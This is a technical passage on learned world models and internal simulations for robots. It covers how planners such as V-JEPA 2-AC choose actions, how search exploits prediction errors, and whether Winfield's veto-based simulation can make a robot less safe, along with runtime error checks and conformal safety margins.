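A learned world model is a neural network, trained on recordings of robots at work, that predicts what a robot's camera would show after a given action. Unlike almost every simulator described so far, it has no rules written by engineers for how a simulated ray meets a wall or how a cube bounces. This helps with objects that are hard to simulate, such as a sponge or a bedsheet, because nobody has to measure their stiffness or friction. But an engineer who wants to know why the network made a wrong prediction has no list of objects or contact rules to inspect.

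### How the robot chooses an action

Some learned world models generate video. Others predict only a representation of the next image, a long list of numbers that a network computes from a picture to capture roughly what is where. Predicting representations takes far less computation.

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, from June 2025, predicts representations. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it in two stages. They first trained an encoder, the network that computes the representations, by having it fill in hidden parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on just under 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm that people were steering by remote control, including both successful and failed attempts. The predictor takes the current representation, the arm's pose and an action (a small change in the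 gripper's position, orientation and opening), and calculates the representation a quarter of a second later.

An operator sets the task with a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The robot then scores each candidate action by

E(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_g‖₁

where

- a is the candidate action;
- s is the arm's current pose;
- z is the representation of the current camera image;
- P(a, s, z) is the representation that the network predicts after the action;
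- z_g is the representation of the goal picture;
- ‖·‖₁ adds up the differences between the two lists of numbers, ignoring their signs.

A low score means that the predicted picture resembles the goal. The robot searches for low-scoring actions with the cross-entropy method. It draws 800 random actions, keeps the ten with the lowest scores, and draws the next 800 from the region around those ten. After ten rounds, it carries out the action at the centre of that region, takes a new picture and starts again.

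The score doesn't check for collisions. If an action knocks over a glass beside the cup, its score gets worse only if the network predicts the fall and the fallen glass makes the picture less like the goal. Unlike Winfield's evaluator, V-JEPA 2-AC therefore never classifies an action as safe or unsafe. Its closest equivalent to a false-safe verdict is a prediction of success for an action that fails on the real arm.

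### Results on two real arms

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a network that imitates recorded demonstrations without predicting what will happen, and with NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generates video. They trained both further on recordings from the collection used to train V-JEPA 2-AC. They tested Cosmos in only one of the laboratories, with the same kind of search that V-JEPA 2-AC used.

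| Task | Octo, 20 trials | V-JEPA 2-AC, 20 trials | Cosmos, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% |

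The weak results are mostly in grasping, where small errors matter. To pick up the cup, the robot had to put one finger inside it and grip the rim, and a slightly inaccurate movement missed the rim. To grasp the box, it had to open its gripper wide enough. Oddly, the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at only grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. With 20 trials per task, part of that difference may be due to chance.

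V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action. In that time it ran 8,000 rollouts of a quarter of a second each, simulating 2,000 seconds at 125 times real time. Cosmos took four minutes to run a tenth as many rollouts, which is slightly slower than real time. Even 16 seconds is too long if anything else is moving, because a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 24 m while the robot is still planning from an old image.

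The robot planned only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues report that longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more planning time. One step was enough because people supplied the long-range plan, as they did for the legged robots. For picking and placing, the robot received three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. It spent four actions working towards the first picture, ten towards the second and four towards the third. A robot that looks one step ahead could get stuck if it had only the final picture, because it might first have to move its arm away from the destination to fetch the object.

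*RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the same encoder and planning method but trains the predictor on a much larger collection of robot demonstrations.

### When the camera moves

The predictor isn't given the camera's position, so it must infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are for the arm, even though the arm's base is often out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well, then used it for all their experiments.

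To measure the effect, they moved the camera around the table through about 50 degrees, recorded 200 random arm movements at each position, and checked which action the network would have chosen to produce each movement. The network's directions were rotated relative to the real ones, and the rotation changed almost in proportion to the camera's position.

Suppose the rotation is 20 degrees and the target is 10 cm away. The arm moves 10 cm, 20 degrees off course, and ends up 3.5 cm from the target (2 × 10 × sin 10°). It then replans with the same rotation and ends up 1.2 cm away. Replanning thus brings the arm to its target despite a permanent error, and in the experiments the gripper always got within 4 cm. But the first movement strayed 3.4 cm to the side of the direct line, enough to hit a glass standing there.

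This error resembles the one in the e-puck's tracking system, whose axes were three degrees out. It is best treated as a wrong initial state, because each rollout starts from a wrong estimate of how the robot's arm is oriented in the picture. A hand-built simulator stores the camera's position as a number that an engineer can look up and correct, but V-JEPA 2-AC's initial state is a grid of 256 image patches with 1,408 values each, about 360,000 in all, and no single value represents the camera angle or the position of the cup.

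Sensing errors are hard to separate from the reality gap in a learned world model, because only the encoder can produce a state in the form that the predictor uses. An engineer therefore can't restart the model from the true initial state to see which is at fault. If the prediction is wrong, the encoder may have left something out, or the predictor may have misused what was there. In the camera example, the picture may also have been accurate, and the predictor may have moved the arm the wrong way through it.

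Experiments can partly separate errors in the representation from errors in the predictor. Assran and colleagues trained another network to turn representations back into pictures. The pictures made from representations of real camera frames showed the arm and the cup in the correct positions. In a rollout of several steps, the predicted cup ended up slightly lower than the real one, so that error probably arose in the predictor. The pictures are blurry, however, and a detail missing from them may still be present in the representation.

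The arm could correct for the rotation by making a few random movements, comparing them with the actions that the network infers, and rotating all later commands to match. Assran and colleagues suggested this but did not use it in their experiments.

### Errors in longer rollouts

To predict several steps ahead, the network takes its own prediction as the next starting point, so its errors accumulate as in the general error bound. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) measured this for three learned world models on data from a Franka arm that it had kept out of their training. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

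| Steps ahead | A-JEPA | LeWM | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.54 | −1.79 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.46 | −4.88 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.33 | −7.24 |

LeWM and PLDM had fairly similar scores after one step and very different scores after eleven, although PLDM's scores varied widely. A single-step test can therefore fail to show that a model becomes useless in longer rollouts. Even A-JEPA's high scores don't guarantee that it predicts the right outcome for a particular object, because the score covers the whole representation and a cup may occupy only a small part of the image.

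### Testing robot policies in generated video

Developers also use learned world models to test how well a policy performs before deploying a robot. A policy here is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The world model generates images, the policy responds with movements, and the world model generates the next images.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the video generator Veo 2 to test robot policies. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it could generate the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras, given a current image and a series of planned arm poses. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. Each generated run lasted 8 seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded.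 The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower success the most. For the best policy, extra objects on the table lowered success the least, a new background lowered it more, and an unfamiliar object to handle lowered it the most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86.

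However, the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The model simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Errors like this probably made the model predict failure for some attempts that would have succeeded. A developer could still use the model to choose the better of two policies, but not to estimate how often either would fail.

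Choromanski and colleagues also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour. When they gave the policy the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" in a scene with a person's hand near the block, the gripper in the generated video touched the hand. In another generated video, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. They then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. These tests confirm that some predicted dangers are real, but finding out how many dangers Veo misses would require testing scenes where it predicted none.

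### Failures that the network predicts as successes

Other learned world models err in the more dangerous direction, predicting success when the robot actually fails. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a recording in which a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. Although the description given to the network said that the attempt failed, the network generated a video of a clean lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed.

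Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, explain that if every recording that starts from a certain scene contains the same action, a network can fit the recordings perfectly while ignoring the action. It only has to learn that in such scenes the cup ends up in the air. It can then predict the same result when the gripper closes 3 cm too far to the left, because no recording shows what happens in that case.

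Researchers tested whether Ctrl-World, a video-generating network, could predict failures by a real Franka arm picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere. They altered the commands from recordings of successful attempts, for example by opening the gripper too early. They ran the altered commands on the arm, kept 30 attempts that failed, and used Ctrl-World to predict each one. A prediction counted as showing a success if its final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

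After further training on successful attempts only, the network predicted success for 27 of the 30 failures. The number fell to 10 when Xu and colleagues added 90 failed attempts and 24 successful ones with altered commands to the training data. The automatic measure probably exaggerates the problem. Three people judged the generated videos for 15 of the failed attempts without knowing which network had produced them. They saw success in 8 videos from a version trained only on successes, compared with 13 by the automatic measure, and in none from the version that had also learned from failures, compared with 6 by the automatic measure.

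Training on failures can also make a network too pessimistic. Xu and colleagues trained another network in the same way for simulated tasks. On one set of tasks, the share of failures it rated as successes fell from 80 to 30 per cent, while the share of successes it rated as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent. On a set of longer tasks, it rated only 2.5 per cent of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.4 per cent of successes as failures, so it rated nearly every attempt as a failure. The robot also did not clearly perform better when it used the improved predictions to choose among several actions.

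The same optimism affects estimates of how good a policy is. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and real success rates for three policies on four tasks with real robots. Its network, also called ProWorld, reached a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.33 for Ctrl-World. But estimates can correlate well with real results and still be systematically wrong. Without failed attempts in the training data, the predicted rate was about 18 per cent plus 0.76 times the real one, so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed almost one time in five. Adding simulated failures to the training data reduced this to about one time in ten. In both cases, strong policies would look slightly worse than they are. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which compared generated videos with a conventional simulator, training the model to follow actions more faithfully reduced the average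 error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

A safety check depends most on finding the point at which an action stops working. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned world models on this, using pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as moving a basket, sharply reduced a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator. In one of the two simulators used, 95 per cent of the models' predictions understated the drop in success rate. A robot relying on such a model could treat an action as reliable just beyond the point where it starts to fail.

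Using another network to judge the generated videos adds a source of error. In *RoboWorld* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o occasionally rated a task as done or nearly done even though hardly anything in the video had changed.

### Why the search finds the model's mistakes

A network can be right about nearly every action and still be wrong about the one the robot chooses. Suppose a robot has one good action, which brings the gripper within 1 cm of a cup, and the network predicts this correctly. All the other candidates would miss by 5 cm. The network correctly predicts the miss for 99 out of 100 of them, but for one in 100 it wrongly predicts a perfect hit. The robot picks the action with the best prediction, so a single mistake among the candidates is enough to beat the good action:

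| Bad candidates tested | Chance of at least one mistaken "perfect hit" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 800 | 99.97% |

The network is 99 per cent accurate in every row. In the last row, the robot almost always chooses an action for which the prediction is wrong. In practice, similar actions tend to share the same errors, so 800 candidates do not give 800 separate chances of a wrong prediction. But the cross-entropy method makes the problem worse, because it draws the next round of candidates from around the one with the wrong prediction. Other search methods have the same problem. According to *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), the problem arises whenever a search concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data.

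More searching also makes the robot more likely to find a good action, so one would expect success to rise at first and then fall. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found this pattern by stopping the search after every round and carrying out the plan it had reached. In their clearest example, a simulated agent had to pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. Its success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted result kept improving.

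The experiments covered 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent.

When Tian and colleagues tried to identify the failing plans from their predicted scores, they did hardly better than chance. The search had selected plans for which the network predicted a realistic future, so even the bad plans had realistic predictions.

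In the two-room task, the mistakes were traced to the training data. The agent moved twice as far per action in the recorded images as in the stored positions. The network learned both movements, so it predicted only half the actual change in position for each action, and the search favoured actions that were too large. The usual check on held-out recordings had not revealed the problem.

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, found the same tendency in a simulated pushing task. The robot succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 rounds of improvement at one decision, in 8 cases with 8 rounds, and in 7 cases with 12 rounds. This is weak support because a single scene accounted for all the changes.

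A failure of this kind needs both an error in the model and a search that finds it. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much each contributes. The model's share is the failure rate that would remain with the best possible search using only the model's own scores, and the rest is due to the search. The best possible search can't be known, but any search that fails less often sets an upper limit on the model's share. In the two-room task, the agent failed 61 per cent of the time after 30 rounds of search and 44 per cent after 11. Because the model was the same, at least 17 percentage points of the failure rate at 30 rounds came from searching too long.

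### What the remedies achieve

Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on the two-room task, with the same 148 problems each time:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 rounds of search | 39% |
| Three times as many candidates per round | 45% |
| Only actions as large as those in the training data | 52% |
| Stopping the search early | 56% |
| Penalty when five networks disagree | 61% |
| Check that predicted movements match the actions | 76% |
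| Further training on corrected positions | 82% |
| 10 rounds of search, then a second plan from the new position | 88% |

Engineers can train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and distrust an action if the networks' predictions differ. In the cup example, if two networks each independently misjudged one bad action in 100, they would both misjudge only one in 10,000. Among 800 bad candidates, the chance of at least one shared mistake would be about 8 per cent, compared with a nearly 100 per cent chance of at least one mistake by a single network. The measured gain was much smaller, probably because the five networks learned the same error from the same faulty positions and so made similar predictions.

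The matching check uses a small extra network to infer how far the agent must have moved between two successive predicted states. If the planned actions add up to a different movement, the plan gets a worse score. The check added at most about 3 per cent to the planning time. It improved results in all seven combinations in which long searches had lost many solved problems. The other combinations showed no significant gain, and in one of them success dropped from 67 to 52 per cent, so it's worth measuring whether a robot needs the check before adding it.

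Short rollouts address a different part of the problem. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) made an influential case for them. Instead of simulating whole episodes, its method trained a policy on many short runs that started from situations that had actually occurred. On simulated walking and running tasks, it needed less experience than earlier methods and eventually performed about as well as the best model-free methods. Short rollouts have the same advantages and limits as the short horizons of the legged robots. They also don't stop the search from exploiting the model's errors within a single step.

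Replanning was the most effective remedy in the two-room task. After 10 rounds of search, the first plan solved 54 per cent of the problems, and a second plan, made from where the agent had ended up, raised this to 88 per cent. Replanning helped less in a task with a robot arm and a cube, raising success from 64 to 70 per cent. All these figures come from simulation and measure only whether the agent reached its goal, not whether it did any damage on the way.

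Engineers can also train the network on its own mistakes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) lets the search choose actions, records their true outcomes, and adds these to the training data. Xu and colleagues' failed attempts with the cup served a similar purpose. A real robot has to carry out the bad actions to collect such data, so the method works for mistakes like dropping a cup but not for collisions with people.

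V-JEPA 2-AC used several of these precautions together on real robot arms. It predicted one action ahead, took a new picture after each action, and considered only movements of up to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in its training data. Assran and colleagues did not test the precautions separately, so we can't tell from their success rates how much each one helped.

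## Whether a faulty simulation can be worse than none

If a robot drives into a hole that its simulation missed, it might have done the same without a simulation. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't show that the simulation made the robot worse off. In his 2014 chapter, Winfield argued that adding an internal simulation cannot make a robot less safe, even if some of its predictions are wrong.

### The argument from the veto

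Winfield needed this argument because nobody can test his robot in every situation it might meet, which makes the robot hard to certify. He therefore started from an ordinary controller that engineers had already shown to be as safe as its design allowed, and asked whether adding the simulation could make the robot less safe.

The simulation can only veto actions, so if it wrongly classifies an action as unsafe, the robot just becomes more cautious. If it wrongly classifies a dangerous action as safe, the controller may carry it out, but the same robot would have done so without a simulation. Winfield concluded that neither error makes the robot less safe than it would be without the simulation.

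The argument covers one wrong verdict at a time, but a robot tests several actions at each decision, and a veto makes it choose a different one. Suppose the controller's first choice, A, is safe and its second choice, B, is dangerous. If the simulation wrongly vetoes A and passes B, the robot carries out B, when without the simulation it would have carried out A.

Winfield's chapter doesn't discuss this case, and the error rates here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose the simulation vetoes 5 per cent of safe actions and passes 10 per cent of dangerous ones, and the robot has one of each to choose from. If the two errors are independent, both happen in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 per cent of such decisions. If one sensing fault causes both, they can happen together in up to 5 per cent, the smaller of the two rates.

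Whether the simulation does more harm than good then depends on how often the controller's first choice is dangerous. Let s be that share of decisions, and j the chance that both errors happen together. In the worst case, the second choice is dangerous whenever the first is safe. Assume also that the robot always finds a safe alternative after a correct veto. The share of decisions that end in a dangerous action is then

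without the simulation: s

with the simulation: 0.1s + (1 − s)j

| First choice dangerous | Dangerous actions without simulation | With simulation, independent errors | With simulation, one fault causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of decisions | 10% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.0% |

The simulation helps a poor controller in every case shown, but it can make a good one much worse. With independent errors, it does more harm than good when the controller's first choice is dangerous in fewer than about 0.55 per cent of decisions. If one fault causes both errors, that threshold rises to about 5.3 per cent. Winfield's assurance was meant for controllers that engineers had already shown to be safe, which a veto can help least and harm most.

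These are worst-case figures, because a robot's second choice is usually safe too, and a new test half a second later may correct the mistake. In the corridor experiment, where the reactive robot was often in danger, the internal simulation clearly helped despite its errors.

### When sensor error counts against the simulation

Winfield's view that sensor error "cannot be held against the internal modelling approach" has a similar weakness, because the same error can harm a robot that uses a simulation without harming one that doesn't.

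Suppose the 10 cm hole from the earlier example is now centred 9 cm to the right of the 6 cm robot's path. Driving straight on would clear it by 1 cm. But the robot locates the hole from a map, and an error in its estimate of its own position makes its world model place the hole 9 cm too far left, directly ahead. The simulation predicts a fall, so the robot rejects that path. The controller's next choice is a parallel path 9 cm to the right, because its goal lies on that side. In the world model, this path clears the hole by 1 cm, so the robot takes it. The real hole is centred on that path, and the robot falls in.

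A robot with the same position error but no simulation would have driven straight past the hole. If that robot had used the map to steer, the error might have harmed it too. Winfield's defence is therefore fair for sensor readings that the controller relies on anyway, but not for readings that affect the robot only through the simulation.

### Robots that do more than veto

In some designs, a single wrong rating is enough to add danger. One such design uses Winfield's 0-to-10 danger scale to pick the least dangerous action when none looks safe. Suppose the simulation wrongly rates a safe action at 10, and correctly rates a low-speed bump at 4 and all other actions at 10. The robot chooses the bump, although without the simulation its controller might have chosen the safe action.

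In Winfield's example of a robot that rescues people, a person is walking towards a hole, and the robot can stop them only by moving into their path. The collision is rated 4 for both of them and the fall is rated 10, so under Winfield's rule the robot chooses the collision. If the prediction is wrong and the person would have stopped at the edge, the robot causes an unnecessary collision.

If the ratings can be compared as amounts of harm, causing the collision is worthwhile only when more than 40 per cent of alarms are correct. Suppose one in 100 people who walk near the hole would fall in, and the simulation has the same error rates as before. It would raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 5 false ones per 100 people, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be correct. In the e-puck experiments the proxies swerved before contact, so a false alarm would only have made the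 robot take a detour.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, distinguish systems that only veto or rank proposed actions from proactive ones that can also suggest actions. They give the rescuing robot as the clearest example of why proactive systems are needed, because its purpose is to leave its task when someone is in danger. Winfield's argument covers only systems that veto.

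People may also treat a robot differently once it has a simulation. Winfield compared the same robot in the same situation, but an owner who trusts the simulation may let the robot drive faster. Suppose the simulation misses a box, and the robot's ordinary sensors detect it 1.5 m away. If the robot takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 m/s², it stops in time when driving at 1 m/s, but at 2 m/s it hits the box at about 1.4 m/s. An owner might also remove other safeguards, as Uber did when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

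### When the argument holds

Winfield's conclusion holds if a veto always leads to a fallback action that engineers have shown to be safe without the simulation. Braking to a stop in a clear area might qualify. At each decision, the robot then does either what it would have done anyway or something safe, so an error in the simulation can't add danger.

For this to work, the simulation must not start actions of its own, and the robot's speed and other safeguards must stay the same. The simulation also must not delay the controller. Winfield warned that waiting for it to finish could slow the robot down. A robot moving at 2 m/s that waits half a second for the result travels another metre before it brakes.

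The fallback must also be safe. *Physical AI* warns that one failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the decision to permit an action and the assumptions behind the fallback. A robot that fails to detect a stairwell may drive towards it and then choose the top step as a safe place to stop.

Even a safe fallback can be disruptive. With a false-unsafe rate of 5 per cent and two decisions a second, a robot would stop needlessly about once every 10 seconds. An owner might respond by weakening the veto, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

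### What the 2015 verification proved

Winfield also argued for certification on the grounds that the simulation and the rules for judging its results are deterministic. The same inputs and timing always produce the same verdicts, so engineers might be able to check the process formally. Determinism requires a simulator that either has no random noise or repeats the same noise each time.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield carried out part of this check in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). They rewrote the rescuing robot's decision rules for a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution of another program and tests whether a stated property always holds.

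They began with a simulated grid of five by five squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. It did prove that a human never fell in if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that human.

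A second tool calculated the probability that each human would fall. The first human never fell, and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, where the hole lay between it and the second human. A program can therefore be proved to satisfy a safety property and still fail most of the time in a case that the property does not cover.

Dennis and colleagues then checked the decision rules alone, without a grid. They gave the program four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. The model checker confirmed that the program chose an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action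 had the same prediction. It also confirmed that the program chose an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative was predicted to do the same or to harm a human.

This proof covers how the program chooses from a set of predictions, not whether those predictions are accurate. In the earlier example, the simulation predicts that A is dangerous and B is safe. A program with these properties would choose B, as the proof requires, and the robot would be harmed. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the system can perform only as well as its simulator, and that it can't tell whether an action will leave the robot with only bad options afterwards. The proof also doesn't cover the program that ran on the e-pucks, which added up weighted scores instead of applying strict priorities.

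Dennis and Fisher later proposed building such systems from separate parts, so that engineers could verify the decision rules independently of the simulator's accuracy, which they would still have to measure.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

A robot can measure some of its simulation's error while driving by storing a prediction and comparing it with what happens. In *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Millard, Timmis and Winfield (2014) used this method to detect a fault in an e-puck robot. They slowed its left wheel slightly, so that it veered left, while the simulated robot still had two good wheels.

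The robot drove at 2.6 cm/s in a round arena 80 cm across. The researchers recorded 15 20-second runs with the fault and 15 without it, all from one starting position, and compared them with 100 simulated runs. At first the slow wheel made no visible difference. After seven seconds, the comparison identified the faulty robot every time. After about nine seconds, the healthy robot reached the wall and turned. The simulated infrared sensors accounted for distance but not angle, so the simulated robot turned differently, and the healthy robot began to look faulty too.

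The simulation therefore has to restart periodically from the robot's real position, and the researchers compared three intervals. Five seconds was too short for the fault to show clearly, and 15 seconds allowed so much drift that false alarms increased. Ten seconds gave almost perfect results, with the best alarm threshold at an error of 57 mm, about a fifth of the distance the robot travels in that time. The best interval may be different for another fault. The researchers also averaged the errors over time to remove brief spikes, but averaging delays detection and can hide intermittent faults.

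In half a second this e-puck moves only 1.3 cm, too little to reveal a slow wheel, so a robot that starts new rollouts every half second would have to keep some of its old predictions. The robot can compare a prediction with reality only while it carries out the action it simulated.

A robot can check its simulation at run time by comparing predictions with what actually happens, but it never finds out what would have happened if it had carried out an action it vetoed. If its simulation wrongly predicts a collision in every doorway, the robot will never drive through one, so the comparison won't reveal the mistake. Run-time comparison can expose actions wrongly judged safe, though sometimes only after the harm is done, but it can't directly expose those wrongly judged unsafe.

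### A robot that reassesses itself

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, used mismatches between predicted and actual positions to decide when a robot should run its simulation again. Before setting off, their wheeled robot simulated its whole drive 10 times and stored the range of predicted positions for each moment. Once a second during the drive, it scored its actual position against these predictions. The score was the predicted probability of being further from the average than the robot actually was, so a score near 1 means that the robot is close to the predicted average. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a position scores 0.32 at one standard deviation from the average and 0.05 at two. The robot calculated a score for each of its three coordinates and used the lowest.

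The researchers tested three conditions, with 20 drives each in simulation and 20 on a real robot. The real robot drove about 4 m over sandbags or towards a cardboard box:

| Condition | Mean score, simulated robot | Mean score, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground included in the world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the world model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle blocking the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

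The score fell in both cases where the world model was wrong, but it fell less on the real robot than in simulation. A designer who set the threshold from the simulated results might therefore miss some real mismatches.

When the score fell below a chosen threshold, the robot ran 10 new simulations from its current position and estimated its chance of finishing on time. In simulated tests of seven thresholds, higher thresholds led to more frequent reassessments and more accurate estimates, but took more time. The check took 0.003 seconds and a full reassessment 46 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk about 70 m. In these tests, the researchers set a minimum spread for the predicted positions, apparently a standard deviation of 1 m. With that spread, a threshold of 0.1 would trigger a reassessment only when the robot was about 1.6 m from where it expected to be, so the method would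 miss errors as small as Millard's 57 mm.

The researchers then ran 10 demonstrations in which a box blocked the real robot's path and the study's first author acted as supervisor. A rule separate from the self-assessment stopped the robot at the box. The robot then reassessed itself and reported "very bad confidence", because it was no longer moving as predicted. The supervisor steered it round the box by remote control, and after another assessment it finished the drive on its own. The self-assessment helped the supervisor decide when to take over, but the separate rule prevented a collision.

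Newer systems use the same comparison to correct the plan or the model. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one method that carries out more of its plan while reality matches the prediction and replans when it doesn't. Another method updates the state of the learned world model with what the robot observes. A robot in *EMPIRIC* (2026) checks whether each step had the expected result. If it lifts two blocks that it believes are glued together and they come apart, it stops, and its software can then revise the plan, gather more information or edit the simulator's code.

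*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that developers report how often a monitor misses a failure, how often it intervenes needlessly, whether a fallback was available and how much useful work the robot lost to caution. These measures would help a great deal in judging whether a particular simulation is worse than none, but developers would still need to compare how the same robot drives with and without the simulation, as in the corridor experiment.

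### Planning with error margins

A robot can also allow for prediction errors in advance by keeping further away from hazards. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, calculate how far from recorded errors. They take a set of practice problems, plan each with the simulator, carry out the plans on the real robot and record the largest gap

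R = max ‖x_t − x̂_t‖, over all times t

where x_t is the robot's real state at time t and x̂_t is the simulated one. If a problem has several possible plans, R is the largest gap for any of them, though in practice the researchers can try only some. They sort the values of R from N practice problems and use as their margin the value at position

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the accepted chance of failure. For α = 5 per cent and 99 practice problems, the margin is the 95th smallest gap. The planner enlarges every obstacle by this margin and shrinks the goal area by the same amount. A plan that succeeds in this stricter version of the simulation will also succeed on the real robot with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

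The method needs at least 19 practice problems to provide a finite margin at the 95 per cent level, and at least 999 for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The guarantee is an average over all problems, so if one job in 20 is on a wet floor, the robot could fail on every wet floor and still meet the 95 per cent target. The practice problems must also resemble the ones the robot will meet later.

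As long as the real error stays within the margin, every action that passes the test is safe in reality, so the simulation can't move the robot from a safe action to a dangerous one. The drawback is more false-unsafe verdicts. With a margin of 5 cm on each side, a robot 6 cm wide needs a 16 cm gap, so it would reject a 10 cm gap that it could have driven through. The method also assumes that the simulated and real paths start from the same state, so it covers the reality gap but not sensing errors, which would need their own margin.

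Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, calculate how far disturbances could push the robot at each step, allowing for its controller's corrections, and use that distance as a safety margin. Because of the corrections, the margin grows more slowly than an uncorrected error would. In tests with a simulated drone, an ordinary planner hit an obstacle in 6 of 31 runs, while the planner with margins hit none. With only 31 runs, the second planner's true collision rate could be as high as about 9 per cent. Adding the margins increased computing time by about 3 per cent.

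The researchers also ran the method 50 times a second on a real four-legged robot, which they tracked with motion capture. The robot walked round an obstacle and stayed within the calculated limits. The calculation assumes that disturbances never exceed a set size, and it doesn't formally cover the error from replacing the robot's curved response with straight-line approximations at each step.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the prediction error of a learned world model, along with a second network that estimates whether a predicted state is safe. The method also keeps the plan close to situations in the recorded data, which should make the search less likely to exploit the model's mistakes. It divides the allowed chance of failure over a whole run among the steps. A limit of 5 per cent over 20 steps allows 0.25 per cent per step, which takes at least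 399 recorded transitions to calibrate. The guarantee assumes that errors during use resemble those in the recordings. That may not be true even in the same room with the same objects, because the planner chooses its own actions.

A margin based on old recordings may become too small if the robot's surroundings change. *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (2026) addresses this by comparing the robot's recent predictions with what happened and adjusting the distance the robot keeps from groups of people. The method can shrink the extra margin until only a minimum separation remains, which makes the robot less likely to freeze in a crowd but also removes the allowance for error.

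All these margins enlarge obstacles that are already in the world model, so they don't protect the robot from an obstacle it never detected, or from a hole in the floor when the simulator treats every floor as solid.
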